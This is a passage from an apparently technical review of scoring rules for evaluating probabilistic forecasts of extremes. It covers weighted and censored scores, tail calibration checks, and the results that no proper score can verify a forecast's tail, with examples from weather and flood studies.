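Censoring avoids these problems. The analyst moves all the values she doesn't care about to a single point, then applies an ordinary score. The censored forecast keeps the whole distribution above the threshold and the total probability below it. If the original score is strictly proper for such distributions, a forecaster gets the best expected score only when her forecast matches the true distribution everywhere above the threshold. She can't do equally well with the wrong probability of crossing the threshold, as she can under a conditional score. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying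 Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, credit de Punder and colleagues (2026) with a method that localises any strictly proper score in this way. Censoring the log score gives the censored likelihood score, and censoring the CRPS with a simple threshold gives the threshold-weighted CRPS.

The two approaches also penalise false alarms differently. On a mild day, the censored likelihood score depends only on the total probability above the threshold, while the threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on how far above the threshold that probability lies. It therefore penalises a 10% chance of 45 °C more than a 10% chance of 35 °C, which suits a user who would have prepared differently for the two.

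### The three forecasters again

Lerch and colleagues applied these scores to the three forecasters from the previous section, with the threshold at 1.64, which outcomes exceed 5% of the time.

| Score | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.575 |
| Conditional likelihood | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.164 | 0.204 | 2.205 |

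Over 10,000 simulated cases, the extremist, who adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast and came first when only the top 5% of outcomes counted, is now last by a wide margin on every score. But the threshold-weighted CRPS hardly separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one, who has no information about the day. Its exact expected values for the two are 0.0189 and 0.0206, a difference of 8%, compared with 18% for the ordinary CRPS.

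Most of the score comes from how far the outcomes exceeded the threshold, and even the perfect forecaster could predict little of that. A fourth forecaster who always gave zero probability to values above 1.64 would score 0.0211 on average, only 12% worse than the perfect forecaster. So a low threshold-weighted CRPS is weak evidence of skill unless the analyst compares it with the score of a forecast that always rules out extremes.

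It helps a little to replace the sudden step with a weight that rises gradually. When Lerch and colleagues did this around 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.053 and the unconditional one 0.062, a difference of about 15%. The gradual weight includes more ordinary outcomes, where the perfect forecaster's knowledge is easier to detect.

### Does the weighting help?

A weighted score discards information by design, so identifying the better forecast with it may require more data. Lerch and colleagues measured how often a Diebold–Mariano test selected the better forecast.

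They first repeated an experiment by Diks and colleagues. The outcomes came from a standard normal distribution, and the rival forecast was a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance. The weighted scores covered only the lower tail. As the threshold moved further out, they enlarged the sample so that five outcomes fell below it on average. With a threshold at the 1% point, for example, the sample was 500.

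In this design the weighted scores appear to become more powerful at extreme thresholds, but the larger samples also help the unweighted scores. In one-sided tests far out in the tail, the unweighted log score had much higher power than any of the weighted scores. This is expected from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because one of the two forecasts was true and the forecasts differed everywhere, not only in the tail.

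The second experiment was designed to favour the weighted scores. The two forecasts differed only above zero, neither was the true distribution, and the sample size was always 100. The first of the experiment's three distributions was a standard normal. The second matched it below zero but had the heavier tail of a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom above zero. The third was an equal mixture of the first two, and should beat whichever of them is false.

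When the truth was normal, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score picked the mixture over the heavy-tailed forecast more often as the threshold rose. When the truth was heavy-tailed, raising the threshold instead reduced the rate at which they correctly picked the mixture over the normal forecast towards zero, and they wrongly picked the normal forecast more often.

This happens because a sample of 100 often contains no outcome above a high threshold. Suppose the true chance of crossing is 1% a day, one forecast gives 1% and another gives 0.1%. There is a 37% chance of no crossing in 100 days. In that case, the censored likelihood score puts the 0.1% forecast ahead by 0.9 nats in total. Because the lead is the same every day, its estimated standard error is zero, so the test appears to give overwhelming evidence for the wrong forecast. A single crossing would instead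 put the 1% forecast ahead by 1.4 nats, if both forecasts have the same shape above the threshold.

A proper score guarantees the right ranking only in expectation, and in a sample without extremes the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. Lerch and colleagues suspect that this also explains why the weighted scores appeared to succeed when the true distribution was normal, because the better forecast there had the lighter tail. They conclude that weighting does little to increase the power of the tests. In their data on US economic growth and inflation, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS generally gave weaker evidence than tests based on the ordinary CRPS.

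Weighted scores are still useful. If two forecasts are identical up to the threshold, the difference between their scores is the same under the plain log score and the censored likelihood score, so censoring loses nothing. If they differ below the threshold, the plain score uses those differences too. This helps when the forecast that is better on ordinary days is also better on extreme ones, as it will be if it is the true distribution. But real forecasts are all imperfect, and one may be better in the middle and worse in the tail. The plain score can then quickly favour the wrong forecast for someone who cares about floods. The weighted score measures performance in the tail, but it may take many years of data to show which forecast is better there.

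### Choosing the threshold

An analyst should fix the threshold before seeing the results. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues add that the user of the forecasts should ideally choose it, rather than the forecaster, who might prefer the threshold that makes her own forecasts look best. Both Allen, Bhend and colleagues and Wessel, Ferro and colleagues show the score over a range of thresholds, which makes a self-serving choice harder to hide.

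There are two common ways to set the level. One is to use a high percentile of past observations at each place, such as the wind speed exceeded at a station on one day in ten. Every place then contributes some extremes that are unusual by local standards. The other is to use a level at which damage begins or a warning applies, such as 27 °C for the daily mean temperature. This is closer to what users need, but some places may never reach it. Those places should still count, since a good forecast must also be right when no extreme occurs.

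The threshold shouldn't be so high that almost nothing crosses it. A summer has 92 days, so one summer at one station would have about nine days above the 90th percentile but only about one above the 99th. If days were independent, there would be a 40% chance of no day above the 99th percentile. Real hot days come in runs, which makes a summer with none more likely. Pooling stations helps less than it would if they were independent, because one heatwave affects many of them.

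A compromise is to add the ordinary CRPS to the threshold-weighted one, which gives a weight of 1 below the threshold and a larger weight above it. The sum is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and ordinary days provide some evidence even if no extreme occurs. However, the ranking of forecasts again depends partly on the middle of the distribution.

### Places with different scales

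Using the same local percentile as the threshold everywhere makes all places cross it equally often, but some places still exceed it by more than others. The threshold-weighted CRPS is in the units of the variable, so a place with large excesses dominates the average, just as the large river dominated the ordinary CRPS earlier.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues call a score locally tail-scale invariant if this doesn't happen above a high threshold. More exactly, once the outcome has passed the threshold, a small error in proportion to the local scale must cost the same everywhere. They prove that the censored likelihood score has this property and the threshold-weighted CRPS doesn't. For analysts who have no density, they propose a scaled version of the threshold-weighted CRPS. Written so that lower is better, and with v(x) for the larger of x and t, it is

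$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|v(X)-v(y)|}{\mathbb{E}|v(X)-v(X')|}+\tfrac12\log\mathbb{E}|v(X)-v(X')| .$$

As before, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The denominator measures how uncertain the forecast is above the threshold.

They illustrated the difference with water levels in the Great Lakes. The scale of the yearly maximum is 0.395 m in Lake Michigan–Huron and 0.175 m in Lake Superior. They simulated 1,000 records of 100 years and compared two models. Model A was correct for Michigan–Huron but made the scale for Superior 50% too large. Model B was correct for Superior but made the scale for Michigan–Huron 50% too large. A score that treats the lakes equally should rank each model first about half the time. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranked model A, whose error was in the smaller lake, first much more often. The scaled version gave a much more even split, except at high thresholds,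 where the different tail shapes of the two lakes also affected it.

The choice of score can also change how models rank on real data. For air pollution in the Piedmont region of Italy, with thresholds of 15 and 30 micrograms per cubic metre, one of two models did better on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the other did better on the scaled version. For yearly maximum rainfall in the northeastern United States, the same model did best on all the scores. In that model, extremes become more frequent as the hemisphere warms. At very high thresholds, though, differences between models remained statistically significant only on the censored likelihood score.

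The scaled score is undefined when no ensemble member exceeds the threshold, because the denominator is then zero. For the five temperatures above, this would happen with any threshold of 33 °C or more.

### Heat warnings in Switzerland

Allen, Bhend and colleagues tested weighted scores on forecasts from the Swiss weather service, MeteoSwiss. They used daily mean temperatures at 149 stations from May to September in 2014–2020, about 150,000 cases at each lead time. They compared the service's 21-member ensemble, a statistically corrected version of it, and a climatological forecast based on each station's previous 45 days.

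For forecasts three days ahead, the ordinary CRPS was 1.07 °C for the raw ensemble, 0.92 °C for the statistically corrected version and 2.37 °C for climatology. The corrected version's advantage over the raw ensemble grew as the researchers raised the threshold, which counts against a common worry that statistical correction harms predictions of extremes by pulling forecasts towards the average. At the very highest thresholds, however, climatology scored best.

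The same thing happened with the service's warning levels, which depend on three days in a row. The researchers scored these with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several days by measuring distances between three-day sequences. They censored it by moving every sequence that didn't meet a level's definition to a single point. The table gives the scores multiplied by 1,000.

| Heat event | Share of cases | Climatology | Raw ensemble | Corrected ensemble |
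|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C or more on one or two days | 2.40% | 92 | 87 | 71 |
| 25 °C or more on all three days, but not 27 °C on all three | 0.45% | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| 27 °C or more on all three days | 0.04% | 0.7 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

Climatology scored best at the top level because it almost always gave such heat a negligible probability, and such heat almost never occurred. The raw ensemble predicted it too often, and the corrected ensemble still did, but less. The result is good evidence that the ensemble gave false alarms, but it doesn't show that a climatological forecast is useful for heat warnings. By the argument above, a forecast that ruled out the top level might have scored about as well. The evidence is also limited, since 0.04% of 150,000 is only about 60 cases, many of them probably from the same few heatwaves.

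### Training on the weighted score

Developers can also use a weighted score to fit a model. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues did this with the British wind forecasts of the previous section, using a regression that turns an ensemble into a smooth distribution. They minimised the threshold-weighted CRPS, with the threshold at each station's 80th or 90th percentile, instead of weighting the CRPS by the observed wind, which had led to too many forecasts of strong winds.

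On new data, the threshold-weighted CRPS improved by an average of about 0.8% with the threshold at the 80th percentile and 1.3% at the 90th, compared with a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. Forecasts of ordinary winds worsened more than forecasts of extreme winds improved. With the 90th-percentile threshold, the ordinary CRPS worsened by 3.64% for a normal distribution and 2.85% for a logistic distribution, both cut off at zero. Groups of stations with larger gains in the tail also tended to have larger losses overall.

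This trade-off arises because neither distribution can match the real winds everywhere, so the developer has to choose where to accept errors. A distribution with a more flexible tail might reduce the conflict, as the Student t distribution did for the Alpine temperatures.

The method needs a lot of data. With at most 21 months of forecasts, training on a single station did little to improve the threshold-weighted CRPS, and only models fitted to many stations together improved it consistently. The higher threshold needed more stations than the lower one. If no training case crosses the threshold, a model that gives crossings zero probability gets the best possible score, so the developer could end up with a model that rules out the events she was trying to predict.

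Combining the ordinary and threshold-weighted CRPS works better than using either alone. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues minimised the ordinary CRPS plus 20 times the threshold-weighted one. With the normal distribution, this kept nearly all of the improvement for strong winds, and the ordinary CRPS worsened by 1.58% instead of 3.64%. They also trained a model on each score separately and averaged the two forecast distributions, giving 60% of the weight to the model trained on the ordinary CRPS. This also kept most of the improvement and avoided most of the worsening in the ordinary CRPS, and forecasters can change the weights later without retraining either model.

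## Can any score or diagnostic show that the tail of a forecast is right?

With any proper score, including the weighted scores of the previous section, a forecast can have an almost perfect expected score and still have the wrong kind of tail. Analysts can learn more by checking the tail directly, but this requires many observed extremes and doesn't show which of two forecasts is more useful.

### Hiding a heavy tail

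The log score gives the shortest proof. Suppose the true density is g, and a forecaster mixes it with a small share ε of some other density h. Her density at any outcome y is at least (1 − ε)g(y), so

$$-\log\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)g(y)+\varepsilon h(y)\bigr]\;\le\;-\log g(y)-\log(1-\varepsilon).$$

The mixture therefore scores at most −ln(1 − ε) nats worse than the true distribution on any day, and so on average. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is about 0.001 nats, whatever h is.

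However, the tail of the mixture depends almost entirely on h. The mixture's chance of exceeding y is (1 − ε) times the true chance plus ε times the chance under h. If h has the heavier tail, the second term becomes much larger than the first as y increases, so the mixture has the same tail parameter ξ as h, however small ε is.

Suppose daily rain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm, so its shape parameter ξ is zero. The forecaster gives 99.9% weight to this distribution and 0.1% to a generalized Pareto distribution with a ξ of 0.5 and a scale of 111 mm.

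| Daily rain above | True chance | Chance under the mixture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 1 in 148 | 1 in 135 | 1.1 |
| 92.1 mm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,670 | 6.0 |
| 150 mm | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 2,800 | about 1,200 |

The true chance of exceeding 92.1 mm is 0.0001 and the chance under h is 0.5, so the mixture gives 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.0006, which is six times the true chance. Even if the mixture lost the full 0.001 nats every day, it would take about 4,600 days, or nearly 13 years, for the likelihood ratio to favour the true distribution by 100 to 1. The CRPS is even less sensitive, since the mixture's expected CRPS is only 0.00006 mm worse than the true distribution's 5 mm.

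### The same result for every proper score

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, proved a similar result for the CRPS and its weighted versions. They cut the true distribution at a high level u and attached a different tail above it. Since the excess CRPS is the integral of (F − G)², a forecast that is right up to u, including the probability p of exceeding u, has an excess of

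$$p^2\int_0^\infty\bigl(\bar H(s)-\bar G_u(s)\bigr)^2\,ds ,$$

where the two functions in the bracket are the chances, under the forecast and in truth, that an outcome beyond u exceeds it by more than s. Moving u upwards makes p² as small as one likes.

The rainfall tails of the first section show how small the excess can be. Suppose 1% of days have more than 50 mm, and the amount above 50 mm is exponential with a scale of 10 mm. A forecaster uses a shape of 0.2 instead of the correct value of zero. The integral is 0.081 mm and p² is 0.0001, so her expected CRPS is worse by 0.000008 mm. Her threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only thresholds above 50 mm, is worse by the same amount, which is 0.008% of the true distribution's expected threshold-weighted score. Yet for days with more than 50 mm, her probability of exceeding 150 mm is about 90 times too high.

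Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to all proper scores with finite expected values. Write S̄(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes follow G, and let M be a mixture of the true distribution G with a share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution H. If outcomes followed M, then M would score at least as well as G, because the score is proper:

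$$(1-\lambda)\bar S(M,G)+\lambda\bar S(M,H)\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\bar S(G,G)+\lambda\bar S(G,H).$$

Propriety also means that S̄(M, H) is at least S̄(H, H). Putting the smaller value in its place and rearranging gives

$$\bar S(M,G)-\bar S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\bigl[\bar S(G,H)-\bar S(H,H)\bigr].$$

The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the mixture's excess score goes to zero as λ shrinks. But the mixture's tail remains as heavy as that of H.

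Asking the forecaster for ξ alone doesn't help either. Suppose some score made the true ξ the unique best report. Take one distribution with ξ = 0.1 and another with ξ = 0.3. A report of 0.1 does better under the first and a report of 0.3 under the second. Now mix the two distributions. The difference in expected score between the reports changes linearly as the share of the second distribution rises from 0 to 1, so at some share in between the two reports tie. But every such mixture has ξ = 0.3, so 0.3 should win outright, which means no such score can exist. The variance has a related problem, but an analyst can avoid it by scoring forecasts of the mean and the mean square and computing the variance from them. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no finite list of quantities that can be scored in this way is enough to recover ξ.

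Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that the problem remains even with a large set of scores, where one score might detect an error that another misses. Suppose that for every forecast with a heavier tail than the truth, at least one score in the set gives a penalty of δ or more. By the last inequality, the bracket must be at least δ(1 − λ)/λ for some score in the set, and this holds for every λ, however small. So if outcomes followed H and the forecast was G, the worst penalty in the set would be infinite. For the CRPS and related scores, swapping forecast and truth leaves the penalty unchanged, so every forecast with too heavy a tail gets an infinite worst penalty. Such a set could detect a wrong tail but couldn't rank two imperfect forecasts, and ranking is the main reason for using scores. A trivial example of such a set is the CRPS multiplied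 by 1, 10, 100 and so on without end.

### How much the result matters at real thresholds

A strictly proper score penalises any given wrong tail, and with enough data the true distribution will score better. The theorems show that this penalty can be arbitrarily small. They also concern the limit of the tail, whereas flood walls are designed for finite water levels. If a forecast is right up to the highest level anyone cares about, a wrong ξ beyond that level does no harm.

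Brehmer and Strokorb similarly note that analysts mostly use ξ to extrapolate to something else, such as a high quantile, and that scores can assess a quantile. But the extrapolation may be very sensitive to ξ. Taillardat and colleagues compare two generalized Pareto distributions for a yearly water level, both with a median of 1. The 100-year level is 99 when ξ = 1 and 138 when ξ = 1.1. Rivers usually have much lighter tails than these, but the example shows that two distributions with the same median can lead to very different designs.

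At any fixed level, lack of data is a more serious obstacle than the theorems. Suppose an analyst uses the log score only to assess the forecast probability that a day's rain exceeds 92.1 mm. The true probability is 1 in 10,000, and the forecast probability is six times that. The forecast loses an average of 0.00032 nats a day relative to the true probability, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 against it takes about 39 years of data at one place. Pooling data from several places only partly reduces the wait.

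### Tail calibration

Instead of asking for one number that covers everything, an analyst can check whether the forecast probabilities beyond a high threshold match what happens. Allen and colleagues split the chance of an extreme outcome into two factors:

$$P(Y>t+x)=P(Y>t)\times P(Y>t+x\mid Y>t).$$

The first factor is about how often outcomes exceed the threshold t. To check it, the analyst divides the number of exceedances by the sum of the forecast probabilities over all days:

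$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\text{number of days with } y_i>t}{\sum_i\bigl(1-F_i(t)\bigr)} .$$

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts made exceedances too unlikely.

The second factor is about severity. For each day on which the outcome exceeded t, the analyst computes

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)} ,$$

which is the PIT of the outcome under the part of the forecast above t. If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tails are too light. The formal definition requires both conditions to hold in the limit as t rises to the highest possible outcome. In practice analysts look at a few high thresholds.

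The severity check uses only days with an observed extreme, but it avoids the forecaster's dilemma because the analyst restricts the forecast to the same range as the outcome. A forecaster who issues the correct distribution every day still gets evenly spread values. The check leaves out false alarms, though, so it should be read alongside the occurrence ratio. The forecast in the previous section that made temperatures above 34 °C 20 times too likely would pass the severity check perfectly, but its occurrence ratio would be 0.05.

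The occurrence ratio isn't enough by itself either. Allen and colleagues give an example in which each day's outcome is exponential, with a rate drawn daily from a gamma distribution. The forecaster also issues an exponential distribution, but draws her rate independently from the same gamma distribution. Her average probability of exceeding any threshold is exactly right. But extremes happen mostly on days when the true rate is low, and her rate on those days is no lower than usual, so she expects the excesses to be much smaller than they are. If the rates have mean 1 and variance 1/4, then above the threshold that 1% of outcomes exceed, 47% of the excesses fall in the top tenth of her conditional distribution. As the threshold rises, that share approaches 100%.

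The usual PIT check can miss faults like these. Suppose the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between an even distribution from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. Her PIT histogram over all days is flat. But the true chance of exceeding 0.9 is 10%, while her two forecasts give 5% and 55%, an average of 30%. The occurrence ratio is therefore one third, and it falls towards zero as the threshold approaches 1. The unfocused forecaster of the first section also has a flat PIT histogram and fails the tail check.

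### A worked example

Suppose a service issues forecasts for 1,000 days, and its probabilities of more than 50 mm of rain add up to 8. Ten days have more than 50 mm, so the occurrence ratio is 10/8 = 1.25. For simplicity, suppose also that every forecast gives the amount above 50 mm an exponential distribution with a scale of 10 mm. An excess of x mm then has z = 1 − exp(−x/10).

| Excess, mm | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 31 | 45 | 70 |
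|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Only two of the ten values are clearly below 0.5 (the third lowest is 0.503), and three are above 0.9, where we would expect one. The first check suggests that the forecasts understate how often heavy rain occurs, and the second suggests that they understate how much falls.

The evidence is weak, though, because even if the service's probabilities were right, ten or more exceedances would occur about 28% of the time, and at least eight of ten z values would exceed 0.5 about 5% of the time. Raising the threshold to get closer to the true extremes would leave even fewer cases.

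Allen and colleagues also combine the two checks in a single curve. For each u between 0 and 1, they count the exceedances with z at most u and divide by the sum of the forecast probabilities. The curve should follow the diagonal. In this example it is far below the diagonal at u = 0.5, where it is 2/8 = 0.25, but close to it at u = 0.9, where it is 7/8 = 0.88. Too many exceedances raise the curve and too large excesses lower it, so the two faults partly cancel. The two parts are therefore worth plotting separately.

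### Rainfall at 112 European stations

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to ECMWF's one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, 81,548 cases in all. Their thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm were roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past daily amounts, so only about 400 cases would have exceeded the highest. They compared four forecasts:

- the raw 51-member ensemble
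- a smoothed version, a logistic distribution with the ensemble's mean and spread
- a statistically corrected logistic distribution
- a statistically corrected generalized extreme value distribution

The three smooth distributions assign any probability below zero to zero rain. Allen and colleagues let the location and scale of the two corrected versions depend on the ensemble's mean and spread, and fitted them by minimizing the CRPS over 20 years of earlier forecasts rerun with the same model.

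The raw ensemble was too narrow and too wet overall, and its tail calibration got worse as the threshold rose. Smoothing improved the tails but seemed to worsen overall calibration. The two corrected forecasts, one logistic and one extreme value, were much better calibrated overall, and the logistic one's CRPS was about 1% better. An analyst using only the CRPS and the ordinary PIT check would probably have chosen the logistic forecast, but its tails were much too light. A logistic distribution has an exponential tail however large the ensemble is.

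The extreme value forecast did less well on the formal tests than in the plots. Allen and colleagues used a binomial test for the occurrence ratio and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for whether the z values were evenly spread. At 10 and 15 mm, the extreme value forecast had mixed results, while the other three forecasts had p-values of zero, to numerical precision, on both tests.

| Threshold | p-value, occurrence | p-value, severity |
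|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At the 5% level, the extreme value forecast fails one of the two tests at every threshold. The tests treat all cases as independent, but a single storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so the true p-values are probably higher. One p-value of 0.04 among six tests is also not unusual.

When Allen and colleagues set the threshold for each station from its past rainfall, the forecasts of how often rain exceeded it became more reliable. However, the amounts above the threshold were still not evenly spread for any method, and the tails of the corrected forecasts were again too light. The study is therefore strong evidence against the logistic tail but only moderate evidence that the extreme value tail was right.

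### What a calibrated tail leaves open

A climatological forecast can pass every one of these checks. In a benchmark that Taillardat and colleagues designed and Allen and colleagues reused, each day's outcome again follows an exponential distribution, with a rate drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/4. Outcomes over all days follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.25. The ideal forecaster knows each day's rate, and the climatological forecaster doesn't. A third forecaster knows the rate but issues an exponential distribution whose mean is 40% too high.

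| Forecaster | Average CRPS, relative to ideal | Average forecast chance of passing the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 1% |
| Climatological | 114% | 1% |
| Mean 40% too high | 107% | 2.4% |

The first two forecasters are perfectly tail calibrated, but only the ideal one is useful for warnings. The value 8.65 is exceeded 1% of the time overall. The ideal forecast gives an 11.5% chance of exceeding it on a day with a rate of 0.25, and about a 1 in 5,700 chance on a day with a rate of 1. The climatological forecast gives 1% on both days.

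A forecast can have the right tail parameter and still give the wrong probability at every level. The third forecaster's distribution has the right ξ, zero, every day, so Taillardat and colleagues regard her as closer to the ideal than the climatological forecaster. The last column of the table suggests otherwise, because she overstates the chance of an extreme by a factor of 2.4 at the 1% level, and the factor rises towards 3.8 further into the tail.

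Grouping the days by information available in advance distinguishes the ideal forecaster from the climatological one. Allen and colleagues divided the days into three groups by their rate and repeated the check in each. The ideal forecaster passed in all three, but the climatological forecaster clearly failed. In real forecasts nobody knows the rate, so an analyst would group by a proxy, such as the season or the ensemble mean. The whole sample already has few extremes, and each group has even fewer.

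Errors on different days can also cancel out. Suppose outcomes are exponential, and a forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide whether to give every extreme 1.5 times or half its true probability. Her average probabilities and the shape of her tail are right, so she passes both checks, although every probability she gives for an extreme is off by 50%.

Calibration also doesn't rank forecasts. Allen and colleagues suggest preferring the forecast that stays tail calibrated when the analyst groups days by the most detailed information. They acknowledge that this rule can't choose between two forecasts if both are miscalibrated, as real ones usually are, or if each is calibrated for a different kind of information. Analysts still need a proper score to rank forecasts, with the tail check as a separate condition.

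### Training a model to have a calibrated tail

Developers can also add the tail check to the quantity they minimise when fitting a model. Wessel and colleagues measure tail miscalibration by sorting the z values, multiplying each by the occurrence ratio, and averaging the distance from the values that a calibrated forecast would give. With n exceedances, sorted values z₁ to zₙ and occurrence ratio O, the measure is

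$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,O\,z_i-\frac{i}{n}\right| .$$

For the ten rainy days it is 0.33. Multiplying the z values themselves by O has an advantage over the combined curve, because too many exceedances and excesses that are too large both raise the products, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling.

This measure isn't a proper score, since a climatological forecast can bring it to zero. But the true distribution also brings it to zero, apart from sampling error, so a developer can add it to a strictly proper score and the true distribution will still have the lowest total if the model can represent it. If the model can't, adding the measure changes which forecast has the lowest total.

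A simulation by Wessel and colleagues shows that overall calibration and tail calibration can conflict when forecasts are combined. They used two forecasts. The first was calibrated overall but not in the tail, and the second had the right tail but was too wide below it. Fitting by likelihood gave the first forecast 72% of the weight. The combination had the best log score, 1.52 against 1.53 and 1.58 for the two components, but was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. A strong penalty on overall miscalibration moved the fit towards the first forecast alone, and a strong penalty on tail miscalibration moved it towards the second.

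They tested the method on three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile. They used 21 months of data for training and the next 15 for testing. The first model was a regression like the one in the previous section, with a normal distribution cut off at zero. The second used a neural network to choose the parameters of the same kind of distribution. The third was a generative neural network that produced 250 possible wind speeds and assumed no particular shape for the distribution. They trained each model on the CRPS alone, and then on the CRPS plus five times either the tail measure or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the change on the test data compared with training on the CRPS alone.

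| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Tail measure | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.77% worse |
| Regression | Weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.09% worse |
| Neural network | Tail measure | 2% better | 16% worse | 0.12% worse |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 10% better | 0.11% worse |
| Generative network | Tail measure | 57% better | 42% worse | 0.98% worse |
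| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 1% better | 0.15% worse |

The figure of 187% looks worse than it is, because the regression's overall miscalibration was small to start with. In absolute terms, its calibration improved more in the tail than it worsened overall. Even so, the threshold-weighted CRPS seems the better choice at these settings, because it gave most of the improvement in the tail, or more, with almost no harm to ordinary forecasts. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a factor of five doesn't mean the same for two terms on different scales.

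A weighted score can help this much, despite the theorems above, because about one outcome in 40 exceeded this threshold. The theorems concern tails that differ where almost no outcomes fall.

Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising only unevenly spread z values, without the occurrence ratio. The z values became more evenly spread, but every other measure became much worse. A model trained this way can issue badly wrong probabilities of strong wind without being penalised, as long as its forecast distribution has the right shape for the strong winds that do occur.

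Wessel and colleagues trained each of the two neural models 100 times on the CRPS alone, changing only the random numbers used in training. The 100 versions of the first network had nearly the same CRPS and were all well calibrated overall, but some had reasonably well calibrated tails and others had severely miscalibrated ones. Neither the CRPS nor the usual PIT check revealed the difference. The generative network's tail calibration also varied widely, and all 100 versions were miscalibrated for extremes. So if a developer trains one network and checks only its CRPS, the quality of its tail depends largely on chance. Both added terms greatly reduced the variation in tail calibration.

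The tail measure improved the first network by only 2% on average because it helped the versions with the worst tails most and could slightly harm those whose tails were already good.

### Looking at the whole distribution of CRPS values

Taillardat and colleagues proposed studying the distribution of a forecast's CRPS values, because their average reveals little about the tail. For an outcome y far above the forecast, the CRPS is close to y minus a constant that depends on the forecast. A climatological forecast has the same constant every day, so its CRPS values on extreme days have the same kind of tail as the outcomes. An informed forecast has a larger constant on days when an extreme is likely, which changes the distribution of its scores.

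To measure the difference, they take the forecast's CRPS values on days when the outcome exceeded a threshold and compute their distance Ω from the generalized Pareto distribution that a climatological forecast should produce. (The distance is the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up squared gaps between two cumulative distributions.) Their index is

$$T=1-\frac{\Omega_{\text{climatology}}}{\Omega_{\text{forecast}}} .$$

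The index is zero for climatology and closer to 1 for forecasts that differ more from climatology. In a simulation of a million cases from the benchmark above, the index ranked the ideal forecaster first, climatology last, and mixtures of the two in the right order between them, at every threshold.

The index therefore separates two forecasters that the basic tail check can't tell apart, but it works only for calibrated forecasts. Forecasters who overstated the mean got a higher index than the ideal forecaster, probably because the index uses only days with an observed extreme and so leaves out their false alarms. Taillardat and colleagues warn that analysts must check calibration first. They leave the theory for later work, so it is still a conjecture, supported by simulation, that the index ranks calibrated forecasts correctly.

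### Scoring only the largest observations

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid the negative result by changing what they score. They divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest, which serves as the threshold. If the data are heavy-tailed and the threshold is high enough, these ratios nearly follow a Pareto distribution, under which the chance of exceeding x is x^(−1/ξ). They then use the ratios to score the Pareto distribution with the forecast's ξ, rather than the full forecast.

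A forecaster can no longer hide a heavy tail in a mixture. If she mixes 0.1% of a distribution with ξ = 0.5 into her forecast, the whole forecast has ξ = 0.5, and the score uses that value. The threshold must also rise as data accumulate, with k growing more slowly than the number of observations. A weighted score with a fixed threshold always covers the same part of the distribution, which may not be far enough out to show the limiting tail.

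For a ratio x, the log score of the Pareto distribution is

$$\ln\xi+\left(1+\frac1\xi\right)\ln x .$$

Setting the derivative of the average score to zero shows that the best ξ is the average of ln x. This is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of the tail parameter. If the eleventh-largest amount in the rainfall example was 50 mm, the ten ratios run from 1.04 to 2.4 and the estimate is 0.33. A forecast with ξ = 0.5 scores 0.30 and one with ξ = 0.2 scores 0.38. Over ten observations, the total difference is only 0.8 nats in favour of the first, so the data hardly distinguish two tails that would imply very different 1,000-year floods.

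Bladt and Øhlenschlæger used simulations to examine how much data the method needs. The true ξ was 1, and the candidates were 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the log score did not clearly tend to pick the true value. With 100,000 observations from a Fréchet distribution (the heavy-tailed form of the extreme value distribution), it picked the true value in essentially all of 100 runs at every threshold they tried. With 100,000 from a Burr distribution, which approaches its Pareto limit more slowly, it did so reliably only far out in the tail. Letting the scale of the data vary by a factor of two made little difference. At one place, 1,000 daily observations take less than three years to collect, and 100,000 take 274 years.

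The real data were 1,340 American car insurance claims, for which values of 0.8 and 1 were practically tied. The theory assumes heavy-tailed, independent observations from a single distribution, so it might suit a comparison of climatological models for yearly floods if the record is long enough.

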